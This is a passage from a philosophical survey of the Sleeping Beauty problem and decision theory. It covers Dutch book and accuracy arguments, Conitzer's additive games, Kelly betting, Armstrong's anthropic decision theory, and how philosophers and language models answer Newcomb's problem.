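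The comparison explains why the loss needn't embarrass a halfer who has already accepted that rational people end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. It gives her no help against a thirder who also follows CDT. Such a thirder gives heads 1/3, values the $40 bet at −$6.67 and refuses it, without supposing that she controls what she does on another day. The halfer can only say that a credence isn't correct just because it saves money. (In a more recent post, Schwarz suggests that the answer to one variant of Sleeping Beauty may depend on whether EDT or CDT should assess the choice of a rule for updating beliefs.)

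### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs assumed in the proof that all the wakings feel alike. Conitzer shows that when the wakings differ slightly, followers of EDT can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders.

In this version Beauty always wakes on both days, and two fair coins determine the colours of her rooms. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second, whose sides are marked "grey" and "opposite", makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's (black if Monday's was white, white if it was black). She can see the colour of her room but remembers no other waking.

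Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin landed grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if that coin landed opposite.

| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −$24 | +$9 + $9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Conitzer argues that halfers and thirders should both give each of these 1/3, since she wakes in a white room exactly once in each. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3. On CDT, the bet is worth 2/3 × $33 − $24 = −$2, and she refuses it. On EDT, buying in the white room is strong evidence that she also buys in a black one. If the coin landed opposite, she expects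 to win $9 twice, so the bet is worth

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

and she accepts it. The same reasoning applies in a black room, so she is sure to lose $2 overall.

Conitzer argues that she goes wrong because her sample is biased. Her policy of buying in black rooms loses money when she wakes in a black room and a grey one. When she sees a white room, she can rule that case out, so she counts the policy's gains without its losses. A thirder who follows CDT would say that evidential halfers normally make two mistakes, one about credences and one about payoffs, which cancel out. In this experiment halfers and thirders have the same credences, so only the mistake about payoffs remains.

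A follower of EDT could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one, but this is hard to believe. Conitzer says that if we see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. We can even suppose that a brain scan has shown Beauty that the colour of a room doesn't affect her decisions. Even without amnesia, two psychological twins in separate rooms, betting from a joint account, would lose money in the same way.

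Conitzer calls this a serious blow to EDT but doubts that the argument extends to cases where an act is evidence about something else, such as a lesion or a demon's prediction. A defender of EDT can also repeat Ahmed's answer to the baseball bets, because given the evidence Beauty has in a white room, buying goes with an average gain of $4. Before the experiment, though, she would have agreed that always buying these bets loses $3 on average. Like the cases where followers of EDT pay blackmailers, this Dutch book counts against the theory only if the agent should still care about her earlier judgment.

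### Games that thirders win

Hitchcock's bets are a single example, and other bets might favour halfers. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result about what he calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and the effect of each choice on her total winnings doesn't depend on her other choices. Conitzer shows that thirders who follow CDT always maximize their average winnings, as calculated before the experiment, while halfers who follow CDT sometimes fail to.

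The proof works because each waking contributes to her average total in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it. In the standard experiment, heads leads to one waking and tails to two, and the two results are equally likely, so all three wakings should count equally. A thirder gives each waking a credence of 1/3, but a halfer gives each tails waking only 1/4, which is too little weight.

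Suppose Beauty presses one of two buttons at every waking. The left button pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and the right button pays $2 per press if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT values left at $1.50 and right at $1, so she presses left and averages $1.50 per experiment. A thirder values left at $1 and right at $1.33, so she presses right and averages $2.

Outside additive games, winnings can be a poor guide to credences. Conitzer discusses a game by James Shaw in which thirders make $200, on either decision theory, when they could have averaged $250. He then describes a game with no coin at all. Beauty wakes three times and presses left or right each time:

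| Times she presses right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

If Beauty is sure that she presses the same button at both of the other wakings, then whichever button that is, pressing the right button this time is worth $100 more than pressing the left. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) therefore presses right every time and gets $100, though always pressing left would get her $200. Halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about in this case, so her credences can't explain the smaller payoff.

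Conitzer also shows that a mistaken belief can increase Beauty's winnings. Suppose a biased coin leads to this game 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, Beauty gets $100 whenever she presses left. If she has the probabilities right, she presses right and averages $99. If she swaps them, she presses left and averages $201, but the higher average doesn't make her belief correct.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies strategies that a forgetful agent would never want to change in the middle of a game. It pairs CDT with a general form of thirding, and EDT with a general form of double-halving. The strategy with the highest average payoff, as calculated before the game, is stable under both pairings, so its success doesn't favour either. Other strategies may also be stable. In the game with three wakings,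 Beauty does best by pressing right at random about 15% of the time, which averages about $221. CDT gives her no reason to depart from that strategy if she already follows it, but it also gives her no reason to depart from always pressing right if she already does that.

Conitzer concludes that the result about additive games gives some support to thirders but doesn't settle the matter. Once awake, Beauty may no longer care about the average calculated on Sunday and may instead prefer to maximize her expected winnings given her present beliefs. A committed halfer would probably rather accept that these two aims can conflict than give up her other principles. She could also adopt a version of EDT. Some other natural class of games might favour halfers, although Conitzer doubts it would be as compelling.

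Conitzer also considers a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and is rewarded immediately with chocolate. Her choices would then reflect her beliefs about her present situation, without the complication of other wakings. But if a halfer and a thirder both care only about their current waking, each will think her own credence gets her the most chocolate, and neither will care about totals over many wakings. He admits that this restricted setup may teach us little that we couldn't learn from the original puzzle.

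### Betting to make wealth grow

All these arguments assume that Beauty wants to maximize her average winnings. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) thinks this is a mistake when Beauty bets repeatedly with the same money. A strategy with high average winnings can still ruin nearly everyone who uses it, as happened to the bold agents in the earlier market example. The cautious agents followed the Kelly criterion, which is to maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth.

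Suppose Beauty can stake a fraction b of her wealth on tails, at even odds, every time she wakes. She goes through the experiment many times and carries her money over. One experiment with heads and one with tails multiply her wealth by

(1 − b) × (1 + b)²

which is greatest when b is 1/3. Her wealth then grows by about 9% per experiment. A thirder who considers a single bet on waking, with a credence of 2/3 in tails, also finds that a stake of 1/3 is best. A halfer who considers a single bet thinks it is a fair coin at fair odds and stakes nothing.

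Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow is immune to Dutch books, while a halfer who uses the same rule is not. In his example, the halfer accepts a bet on Sunday that doubles her wealth on tails and reduces it by slightly more than a third on heads. At each waking, she accepts another bet that raises her wealth by half on heads and reduces it by slightly less than a third on tails. She ends up very slightly poorer after heads and about 11% poorer after tails.

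But the rule for accepting bets scores each waking bet by itself, as CDT does. A halfer who follows EDT would expect to take the waking bet twice after tails. She would calculate that one heads experiment and one tails experiment would together multiply her wealth by about 3/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/3, so she would refuse. If she could choose her own stake, the same reasoning would lead her to bet 1/3 of her wealth, as a thirder who follows CDT would. A thirder who follows EDT would stake 3/5, and her wealth would grow by only about 1% per experiment. Changing the goal from average winnings to growth therefore changes the stakes, but the same two combinations still do best. This is as expected, because the logarithm of Beauty's wealth is a sum of contributions from her separate bets, which makes maximizing growth an additive game in Conitzer's sense, with payoffs measured in logarithms instead of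 dollars.

Many people also have no reason to aim for growth. It matters to someone who will reinvest her winnings through a long series of experiments, but much less to someone who takes part in only one, or who values each dollar equally. Winkler's point about betting plans applies here too, since a halfer who wants her wealth to grow can decide on Sunday to stake a third at every waking.

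## Whose payoffs and errors are counted

When Beauty bets on Monday and again on Tuesday, she keeps the winnings from both bets, so it seems natural to add them together. Adding them is less obviously right when they go to different people. Suppose the earlier machine that creates people in sealed rooms now creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. It then offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should each person pay for it?

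SIA gives tails a credence of 2/3 and SSA gives it 1/2, but as with Beauty's tickets, the price also depends on whether the buyer treats the other person's choice as linked to her own. Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory, which does not use these credences. The buyer uses only the probabilities an outsider would give the coin, her own values, and the fact that identical people in identical rooms will choose alike. She then makes the choice that would have the best results if everyone in her position made it.

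Let the price be x. If the buyer adds up everyone's gains, buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

and she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she cares about the average gain per person, it is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x

and she should pay up to 1/2. Neither calculation uses a credence about which room she is in, and both give the coin even odds. The two buyers can agree about all the facts. They disagree about whether a gain that goes to two people is twice as good as the same gain for one.

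Armstrong extends the method to people who aren't identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the choices two agents can jointly make, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. "We will choose alike" is self-confirming for identical people, but "We will choose differently" isn't, because two identical people who both believed it would still make the same choice. A follower of anthropic decision theory accepts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility. Armstrong has no general rule for dividing the gains when the agents prefer different linkings. He recommends the theory for its practical benefits and doesn't claim that it is the ideal one.

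### Selfless and selfish buyers

Some agents care only about a cause, such as a charity that will receive all their winnings. They will pay up to 2/3, like the buyer who adds up everyone's gains, because two winning coupons bring the charity twice as much as one.

Selfish buyers are harder to deal with. Call the two people the machine might create Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads it is equally likely to create either. If Sleeping Beauty is selfish, she doesn't care what Snow White wins when both exist. But does she care what happens if the coin lands heads and the machine creates only Snow White? If she identifies with a particular body, she doesn't. If she identifies with a state of mind, she does, because the only person in that world has exactly her state of mind. Armstrong calls these two attitudes physical and psychological selfishness. From Sleeping Beauty's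 point of view, the payoffs from buying are:

| Her aim | Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average gain | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Physically selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

Not all of these prices rest on the same assumptions. In the original experiment, a Beauty who cares about a cause, a total or an average can work out the best policy on Sunday, and Armstrong assumes that she can commit her later selves to it. The people in the rooms had no earlier chance to plan, so he also assumes that a problem's history doesn't matter if the choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. On that assumption, they should choose as if they were copies of someone who had planned ahead.

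Selfish copies want different things, so an earlier self can't simply commit them to a shared plan. Armstrong therefore needs a further principle, that agents should make the same choices in two problems if the possible joint choices and each agent's payoffs are the same in both. A psychologically selfish buyer then pays 1/2 because her payoffs are the same as those of someone who cares about the average. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object that appealing to joint choices brings in evidential decision theory. He answers that selfish agents would all like everyone to follow the principle, and could regard it as a deal. But a causal decision theorist can want others to keep a deal and still see no reason to keep it herself.

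The physically selfish buyer's reasoning also comes very close to using an anthropic credence. She ignores the case in which only Snow White exists. The remaining cases have probabilities of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, which is 1/3 and 2/3 once we rescale them to add up to 1. Those are SIA's credences. The psychologically selfish buyer counts Snow White's case as her own and gets SSA's even odds. So choosing between the two kinds of selfishness looks a lot like choosing between SIA and SSA. (Armstrong himself doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, since agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to.)

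A buyer who cares about the average has to choose whom to include in it, much as someone using SSA has to choose a reference class. If her average covers n bystanders as well as the people in the rooms, her highest price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.65 with ten, and almost exactly 2/3 with a thousand. Including bystanders in the reference class similarly pushed SSA's answer towards SIA's.

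### Values that look like credences

Someone who pays 2/3 for the coupon might think tails twice as likely as heads, or might think them equally likely and count every gain after tails twice. Her choice depends only on the product of the probability and the weight she gives the gain. If every bet has this structure, no number of purchases will show which explanation is correct.

Armstrong gives an example in his treatment of the Doomsday argument, which uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests, because each of us is more likely to find ourselves this early in history if there will never be many people. Suppose someone uses no anthropic reasoning but wants to raise the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. There is a 50% chance of an event that will save humanity. If it happens, a trillion people will live in all, and if it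 doesn't, only 100 billion. She can have a coupon that pays £1 if humanity is saved, or one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. Only the coin coupon can pay out in the smaller population, where a pound raises the average ten times as much, so it is worth 5.5 times as much to her. An onlooker would think she expected extinction, although she gives survival the same probability as heads.

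Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher can be reinterpreted in the same way. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two universes, which they consider equally likely, and one has a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher uses SIA to declare the larger one almost certain before anyone has done the experiment. Most people find this absurd. Armstrong says that a philosopher who cares about everyone's total gain should bet at those enormous odds, because if the universe is large, a trillion trillion copies of him will win the same bet. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds. (By Armstrong's own definitions this applies only to psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher would accept the enormous odds too.)

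Bets can't decide between SIA and SSA, and Armstrong considers this one of the strongest arguments against using probability in these cases. That alone wouldn't be enough, because bets also failed to reveal credences in Bradley and Leitgeb's forged-money example, where the coin still had an ordinary probability. But Armstrong adds that the other usual ways of giving a probability meaning fail as well. For instance, somebody who claims to be right half the time could mean half of her guesses or half of the experiments. His method also gives answers in some cases with infinitely many observers, where SIA and SSA break down.

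But people use credences for more than betting. A person in one of the rooms may wonder whether there is somebody next door, and how surprised she should be if there isn't. A cosmologist wants to know which theory her observations support. Hannes Leitgeb describes a universe in which an early quantum event had a 50% chance of making the universe expand forever and a 50% chance of making it repeat its history endlessly. He argues that thirders should be certain that history repeats, since that possibility contains infinitely more people in our situation. Whether or not this objection to thirders succeeds, knowing how an altruist should bet doesn't tell the cosmologist whether to believe that the universe repeats.

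*Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about the people in the rooms. If both guess tails and are right, there are two correct guesses, but according to the post, adding them up measures the expected utility of guessing tails, not the probability that the coin landed tails. The post then tries to find the probability with a computer simulation that tosses the coin and, after tails, picks one of the two rooms at random as "my room". Heads comes up in half the runs, so the post concludes that each person should give heads a probability of 1/2.

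A commenter objected that thirders would write a different program, which would first pick one of the two rooms and then check whether anyone was in it. Of the four equally likely combinations of coin and room, only heads with the second room is empty, so heads accounts for one of the three occupied combinations. Each program's answer follows from how it selects "me". The reply to Armstrong is right that a betting policy leaves out something people want to know, but it offers no way to find it out.

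### Scoring credences by their errors

Another approach is to ignore payoffs and ask whose credences are closer to the truth. A common measure of error is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain has an error of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Squaring the errors removes a forecaster's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 80%. If the error were the plain difference, she would expect an error of 0.32 from announcing 80% and only 0.20 from announcing 100%, so she would expect to do better by exaggerating. With squared errors, she expects 0.16 from announcing 80% and 0.20 from announcing 100%, and no other announcement beats 80%. A score is called strictly proper if people always expect their own credence to do best on it.

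Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, apply this score to Sleeping Beauty. Let h be her credence in heads on waking. After heads, she has an error of (1 − h)² at her only waking. After tails, she has an error of h² at each of two wakings. The expected total error is therefore

1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2h = 1 − h, so the best credence is 1/3. If we instead average the errors within each experiment, the two errors of h² after tails count as one, and the expected average error is

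1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × h²

which is lowest when h = 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Expected total error | Expected average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

This is the old disagreement about whether to count wakings, as the total does, or tosses, as the average does. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, heads and tails each leave only one possible waking, and both methods give 1/2.

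Accuracy scores may not be free of payoffs, either. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) uses a theorem by M. J. Schervish to show that a proper score can be read as the loss someone should expect from acting on a credence, before she knows what decisions she will face. For example, to interpret squared error this way, suppose that a seller offers a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true, at a random price between $0 and $1, and that a person with credence c buys it whenever the price is below c. If the claim is true, she misses the bargains priced above c, which costs her (1 − c)²/2 on average. If the claim is false, she wastes money on tickets priced below c, which costs her c²/2 on average. In both cases, her average loss is half her squared error. So if Beauty gets such an offer at every waking and all the offers count, adding up her squared errors amounts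 to adding up her losses.

Levinstein acknowledges the rival view that accuracy is valuable in itself. Someone who holds this view can ignore the tickets, but must still decide whether Beauty makes one error or two when she is wrong on both days.

### Should errors be added or averaged?

Kierland and Monton think Sleeping Beauty may adopt either of two aims. She might want all her opinions, taken together, to be as accurate as possible, in which case she should minimize the sum of their errors. Or she might care only about the opinion she has now. They say she should then minimize the average error, because she doesn't know which waking this is.

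Kierland and Monton are less permissive when tails creates a duplicate of Beauty on another planet instead of waking her again. They recommend 1/2 here, because a person shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to reduce other people's errors. But suppose everyone will suffer pain on Monday afternoon in proportion to the error in her own credence. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has an ethical reason on Sunday to arrange for a credence of 1/3. Kierland and Monton regard this as an ordinary conflict between ethical and epistemic goals. It also matches Armstrong's distinction between totals and averages, applied to errors instead of money.

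In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes argues that the average is the natural measure. The argument starts from time-slice rationality, which for beliefs means that what a person should believe now doesn't depend on which past or future people are her. If Beauty adds up only her own errors, she should answer 1/3 when tails wakes her twice and 1/2 when tails creates a duplicate of her. Time-slice rationality rules this out, because the only relevant difference between the cases is whether the two tails awakenings belong to the same person.

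A thirder can avoid this objection by adding up the errors of everyone Beauty might be, whether or not they are the same person. That gives 1/3 in both cases. Builes would answer that Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her present moment, and should estimate that accuracy by averaging when she doesn't know which moment it is. Builes compares her to a selfish person choosing between two societies without knowing who she will be. One has three members with wellbeing levels of 10, 20 and 30, and the other has two members at 25. The first has the higher total, but the selfish person should choose the second, because she can expect 25 there and only 20 in the first.

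This explains why Beauty should average over the days. It doesn't tell her how much weight to give to heads. Builes uses the coin's objective chance of 1/2, but Beauty is trying to estimate her present error after waking, and a thirder then has a credence of only 1/3 in heads. The thirder's estimate is

1/3 × (1 − h)² + 2/3 × h²

which is lowest at 1/3. A halfer who estimates her present error with her own credence finds that 1/2 is best. Builes says in a footnote that the average should really weight each moment by one's credence in being at that moment. If Beauty does this for the coin as well as the day, she gets back whatever credence she started with, as she must with any strictly proper score. Caring only about one's present accuracy therefore can't decide between halfers and thirders.

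Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, avoids the problem by judging from Sunday, when everyone agrees that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. He asks which updating plan she should expect, on Sunday, to make her later beliefs most accurate. If only Monday's accuracy counted, she should plan to wake up certain that it is Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. But after tails she would be just as certain on Tuesday that it was Monday, so Schwarz thinks Tuesday's accuracy should count too. He shows that, for every strictly proper score, averaging accuracy over the two days leads to Lewis's answer of 1/2, while adding it leads to 1/3.

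Schwarz prefers averaging errors to adding them. Suppose Fred will go to sleep and wake up on one moon if a coin lands heads, but a teleporter will make two of him, on different moons, if it lands tails. If Fred adds errors, he should become more confident of tails overnight, although he loses no memories and learns nothing unexpected. Schwarz finds this wrong, partly because he thinks an ideally rational person's present credence should match what she expects her future credence to be.

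Schwarz also objects that adding errors penalizes larger groups. One person with a credence of 0.4 in a true proposition has an error of 0.36, while a hundred people with a credence of 0.9 in it have a total error of 1, so one badly informed person would seem better than a hundred well-informed ones. This objection is weaker than the one about Fred, because Beauty is choosing a credence, not how many times she wakes. Adding a fixed bonus for each waking would change how the score ranks groups of different sizes without changing which credence gives her the best expected score.

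Schwarz concedes that accuracy can't show that adding up errors is a mistake, because the dispute is about how to measure expected accuracy. He also accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. But he claims that the best plan for someone who may lose her memories still leaves her with a credence of 1/2. Thirders who think that people should believe what their present evidence supports can accept his calculation and keep their answer of 1/3.

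Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, finds a further difficulty with this kind of averaging. Schwarz averages over all the later moments at which Beauty's beliefs come directly from the plan she made on Sunday. Which moments these are depends on exactly when she loses her memories. If she forgets Monday even after heads, she wakes on Wednesday with nothing later than Sunday to go on, so Wednesday counts as well. Philosophers have described the experiment in different ways without noticing that this could matter:

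| When Beauty loses her memories | Weight of Monday after heads | Weight of each uninformed waking after tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night, only after tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Monday night, whatever the coin (Lewis) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday night, and Tuesday night after tails (Elga) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/7 |

What Beauty will remember on Wednesday seems irrelevant to what her credence should be on Monday. Ackermans also describes a version in which tails leads to a million wakings, with Beauty's memories erased after each. She immediately learns the day on every waking except Monday's and Tuesday's. Under Schwarz's rule, when she wakes without knowing the day, she should be about 99.9998% sure of heads, because the other 999,998 wakings get nearly all the weight assigned to tails.

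Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. This brings the answer back to 1/2 in all these versions, but it makes her credence depend on her dreams. Suppose she has a lucid dream early on both mornings and forgets Monday, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she should give 1/4 to each combination of day and coin result. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads with Tuesday, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3.

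Ackermans also asks why Beauty, planning on Sunday, should discount any of her future errors. She is as likely to be woken on both Monday and Tuesday, after tails, as on Monday alone, after heads, and she will be right or wrong at each waking. If she gives every waking full weight, she adds up her errors and the answer is 1/3. A halfer can reply that the two tails wakings share a single toss, and that being wrong about it twice is no worse than being wrong once.

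## Principles, intuitions and whether there is a right answer

When two people agree on every calculation but disagree about which one matters, more calculations won't help them, so they need some other reason to prefer a theory. Clifton and DiGiovanni turn to principles that people accept because they seem right in themselves, such as Occam's razor and the principle of indifference. A causal decision theorist would add causal dominance, the principle that you should prefer one act to another if it is certain to cause a better outcome.

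### Principles accepted for their own sake

Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses over complicated ones. Defending it by its past success would be circular, because past observations fit "simple theories predict well" and "simple theories predict well until tonight and then stop" equally well, and we prefer the first only because it is simpler.

The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to rank. A thirder who applies it to Sleeping Beauty's three possible wakings gets 1/3 for heads. A halfer who applies it to the two results of the toss, and then to the two days after tails, gets 1/2. Both treat similar possibilities alike, but they disagree about which possibilities to compare. (Elga's own argument needs indifference only between the two tails wakings, which Lewis accepted too.)

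Causal dominance needs a similar decision. Suppose a student dislikes studying, so whether she passes or fails, she would rather not have studied. She should still study, because studying makes her more likely to pass. Everybody therefore restricts dominance reasoning to circumstances that don't depend on the act. Causal decision theorists mean circumstances that the act doesn't affect, while evidential decision theorists mean circumstances that it gives no evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, the choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, but it does give evidence about it. Both restrictions give the right advice about exams and nearly everything else, so any confidence in dominance that people have gained from everyday life supports the two versions equally.

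One can still ask which version is more plausible in itself. But evidential decision theorists have a principle that also sounds hard to deny, that an agent should not perform an act if they would expect a better outcome after learning that they had performed the other act.

Someone who accepts several principles also has to decide how much each should count. In Bostrom's original case of the presumptuous philosopher, the larger universe has a trillion times as many observers as the smaller one, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by a trillion. One common way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a theory's probability for each extra binary digit needed to state it. The theory of the larger universe would then have to be about 40 digits longer than its rival for the two principles to cancel out. Many people think SIA is far too confident here, but neither principle determines how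 much to discount the other.

### Starting from verdicts

Most people start with an answer to these puzzles rather than a principle. Spencer quotes Nozick's 1969 report that almost everyone he asked found the right choice in Newcomb's problem obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over which choice it was, and each half thought the other was "just being silly".

In a later essay, DiGiovanni argues that people who choose a theory because it fits such verdicts are doing decision theory backwards. They are like a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino without working out the odds. It seems obvious to her that she should play, so she concludes that she will probably win. To say that she should play is to say that the reasons for playing outweigh the reasons against it. Her verdict can't be one more reason, because any support it has comes from the reasons it sums up. By contrast,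 the claim that an act would cause a better outcome identifies something that makes the act worth choosing, and it may not need any deeper justification.

DiGiovanni thinks verdicts are useful for finding reasons. Like most people, DiGiovanni feels strongly that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case, apparently because choosing isn't about producing good news. DiGiovanni also feels strongly that one should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, seemingly because the copy is logically guaranteed to make the same choice. But cooperating for that reason sounds like producing good news too. DiGiovanni would settle the conflict by examining the two reasons, not by looking for a theory that delivers both verdicts. FDT delivers both because it treats the agent as an algorithm that runs in both players, but DiGiovanni thinks wanting to cooperate is no reason to believe that one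 is an algorithm.

Someone could answer that her strong verdict is a sign of good reasons she hasn't yet put into words, just as an experienced chess player senses that a move is bad before seeing why. But the chess player has learned from thousands of games, and nobody has kept a record of how often unexplained hunches about strange decision problems turned out to have good reasons. DiGiovanni would take such a record seriously.

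That is a fair demand, but I think it applies to principles as well. DiGiovanni says it doesn't, because finding a principle compelling isn't a prediction, so it makes no sense to ask how reliable the feeling is. This argument works if accepting a principle just means being prepared to endorse it. But if there is a fact about which principle is correct, people can be wrong about it, and we can ask how often they are.

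DiGiovanni's argument also threatens most Dutch book arguments, as the essay acknowledges. The scheme that costs a causal decision theorist 20 cents shows that his choices on Monday and Tuesday fit together badly, but it doesn't show anything wrong with his reason for either choice.

### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

Many philosophers prefer a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They start with verdicts and principles that seem right, look for conflicts, and give up whichever belief they hold less firmly, repeating this until everything fits. DiGiovanni accepts the method as a way of discovering reasons, but objects to treating the verdicts themselves as support for a theory.

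Suppose someone starts out believing that she should take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke despite the lesion, and pay $100 to avoid the bomb. None of the three main theories in its standard form agrees with all of these verdicts, so if she wants to adopt one of them, she must give something up:

| Theory she adopts | Verdict she gives up | How she can explain its appeal |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take one box | Before the prediction, it pays to become a one-boxer |
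| EDT | Smoke despite the lesion | In real life, the urge to smoke would already reveal the lesion |
| FDT | Pay $100 to avoid the bomb | In real life, nobody has predicted the choice so accurately |

She could stop at any of these points. Her remaining beliefs would fit together, and she could explain why the verdict she gave up had once attracted her. Where she stops depends mostly on which belief she held least firmly at the start. New arguments can still trouble her, but she can often answer them without changing sides. For example, a causal decision theorist can respond to the sale of the two boxes by giving up precise probabilities.

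Halfers and thirders can reach stable positions in the same way. A follower of Lewis keeps the rule that credences shouldn't change without new evidence, and accepts a credence of 2/3 in heads on learning that it is Monday. A thirder finds that credence too implausible to accept and gives up the rule. Reflective equilibrium can show that a person's views are coherent, but both camps can meet that standard and still disagree.

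This is easy to overlook when one's own verdicts seem like shared data. For instance, the abstract of *Rational monism and rational pluralism* (2021) recommends a theory on which different quantities make options rational on different occasions. It claims that the theory handles both the unstable problems that trouble CDT, such as the game with two doors, and the "Newcomb problems that challenge evidential decision theory". But a convinced one-boxer doesn't think Newcomb's problem challenges EDT.

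### What the experts think

If careful people end up in different places, it might help to count them. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give the overall figures, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post, gives those for specialists in decision theory:

| Puzzle and group | Number who answered | Views they accepted or leaned towards |
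|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, all philosophers | 1,071 | 39% two boxes, 31% one box |
| Newcomb's problem, decision theorists | 48 | 73% two boxes, 21% one box |
| Sleeping Beauty, all philosophers | 429 | 28% one-third, 19% one-half |
| Sleeping Beauty, decision theorists | 13 | 54% one-third, 8% one-half |

The figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the puzzle well enough. On Sleeping Beauty, 40% of those who answered were undecided, and only 3% said there was no fact of the matter.

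Specialists clearly lean towards two-boxing. They also seem to favour 1/3, but the sample was 13 people, of whom seven (54%) favoured 1/3 and one (8%) favoured 1/2. If the same specialists hold both majority views, they have one of the two combinations that avoid Hitchcock's Dutch book, but we can't tell from the published percentages whether the same people hold both.

A two-boxer could cite the specialists as the people who have studied the arguments most closely. A one-boxer could reply that students who find two-boxing natural are more likely to become decision theorists, or that they pick up the view from their teachers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* goes further and calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". It then ranks other fields of philosophy by how much they favour one-boxing, and remarks that every field did better than decision theory by the "getting more utility in Newcomb's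 problem" metric. That metric assumes one-boxing is right, which is the question the survey was supposed to help answer. To use experts as evidence, we need some reason to think they are good at this kind of question. The usual reason is a record of correct answers, which we can't check without knowing some of the answers.

Non-specialists have tended to go the other way. After Martin Gardner discussed Newcomb's problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their opinions, and about 74% of them would have taken one box. More recently, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reported that the major language models of early 2026 all one-box. It also cites research from 2024 in which more capable models were more likely to one-box, whereas among philosophers, specialists are more likely to two-box. Neither pattern is much evidence about the right answer without an explanation of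 what causes it. A comment on an earlier poll, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, notes that one would expect the models to answer this way if their training data included LessWrong, where one-boxing is the usual view.

### A right answer that opponents can't be shown

The lack of a neutral standard could mean only that some truths are hard to prove to people who don't already accept them, just as a witness can know who stole a purse without being able to prove it in court. An argument may fail to persuade someone because of what she already believes, but her beliefs don't affect whether its conclusion is true.

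This view makes it reasonable to be uncertain about decision theories and to hedge. In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist should often follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be right. If many people decide as she does, EDT counts her choice as evidence about what all of them will do, which raises the stakes if EDT is right. Newcomb's problem is a simpler example of hedging. Suppose someone is 90% confident in CDT and 10% in EDT. Two-boxing is $1,000 better if CDT is right, and one-boxing is $979,000 better if EDT is right. Weighted by her confidence, that is $900 against $97,900, so she should take one box. A causal decision theorist may well object to weighing these figures against each other, since she thinks the second measures nothing that matters.

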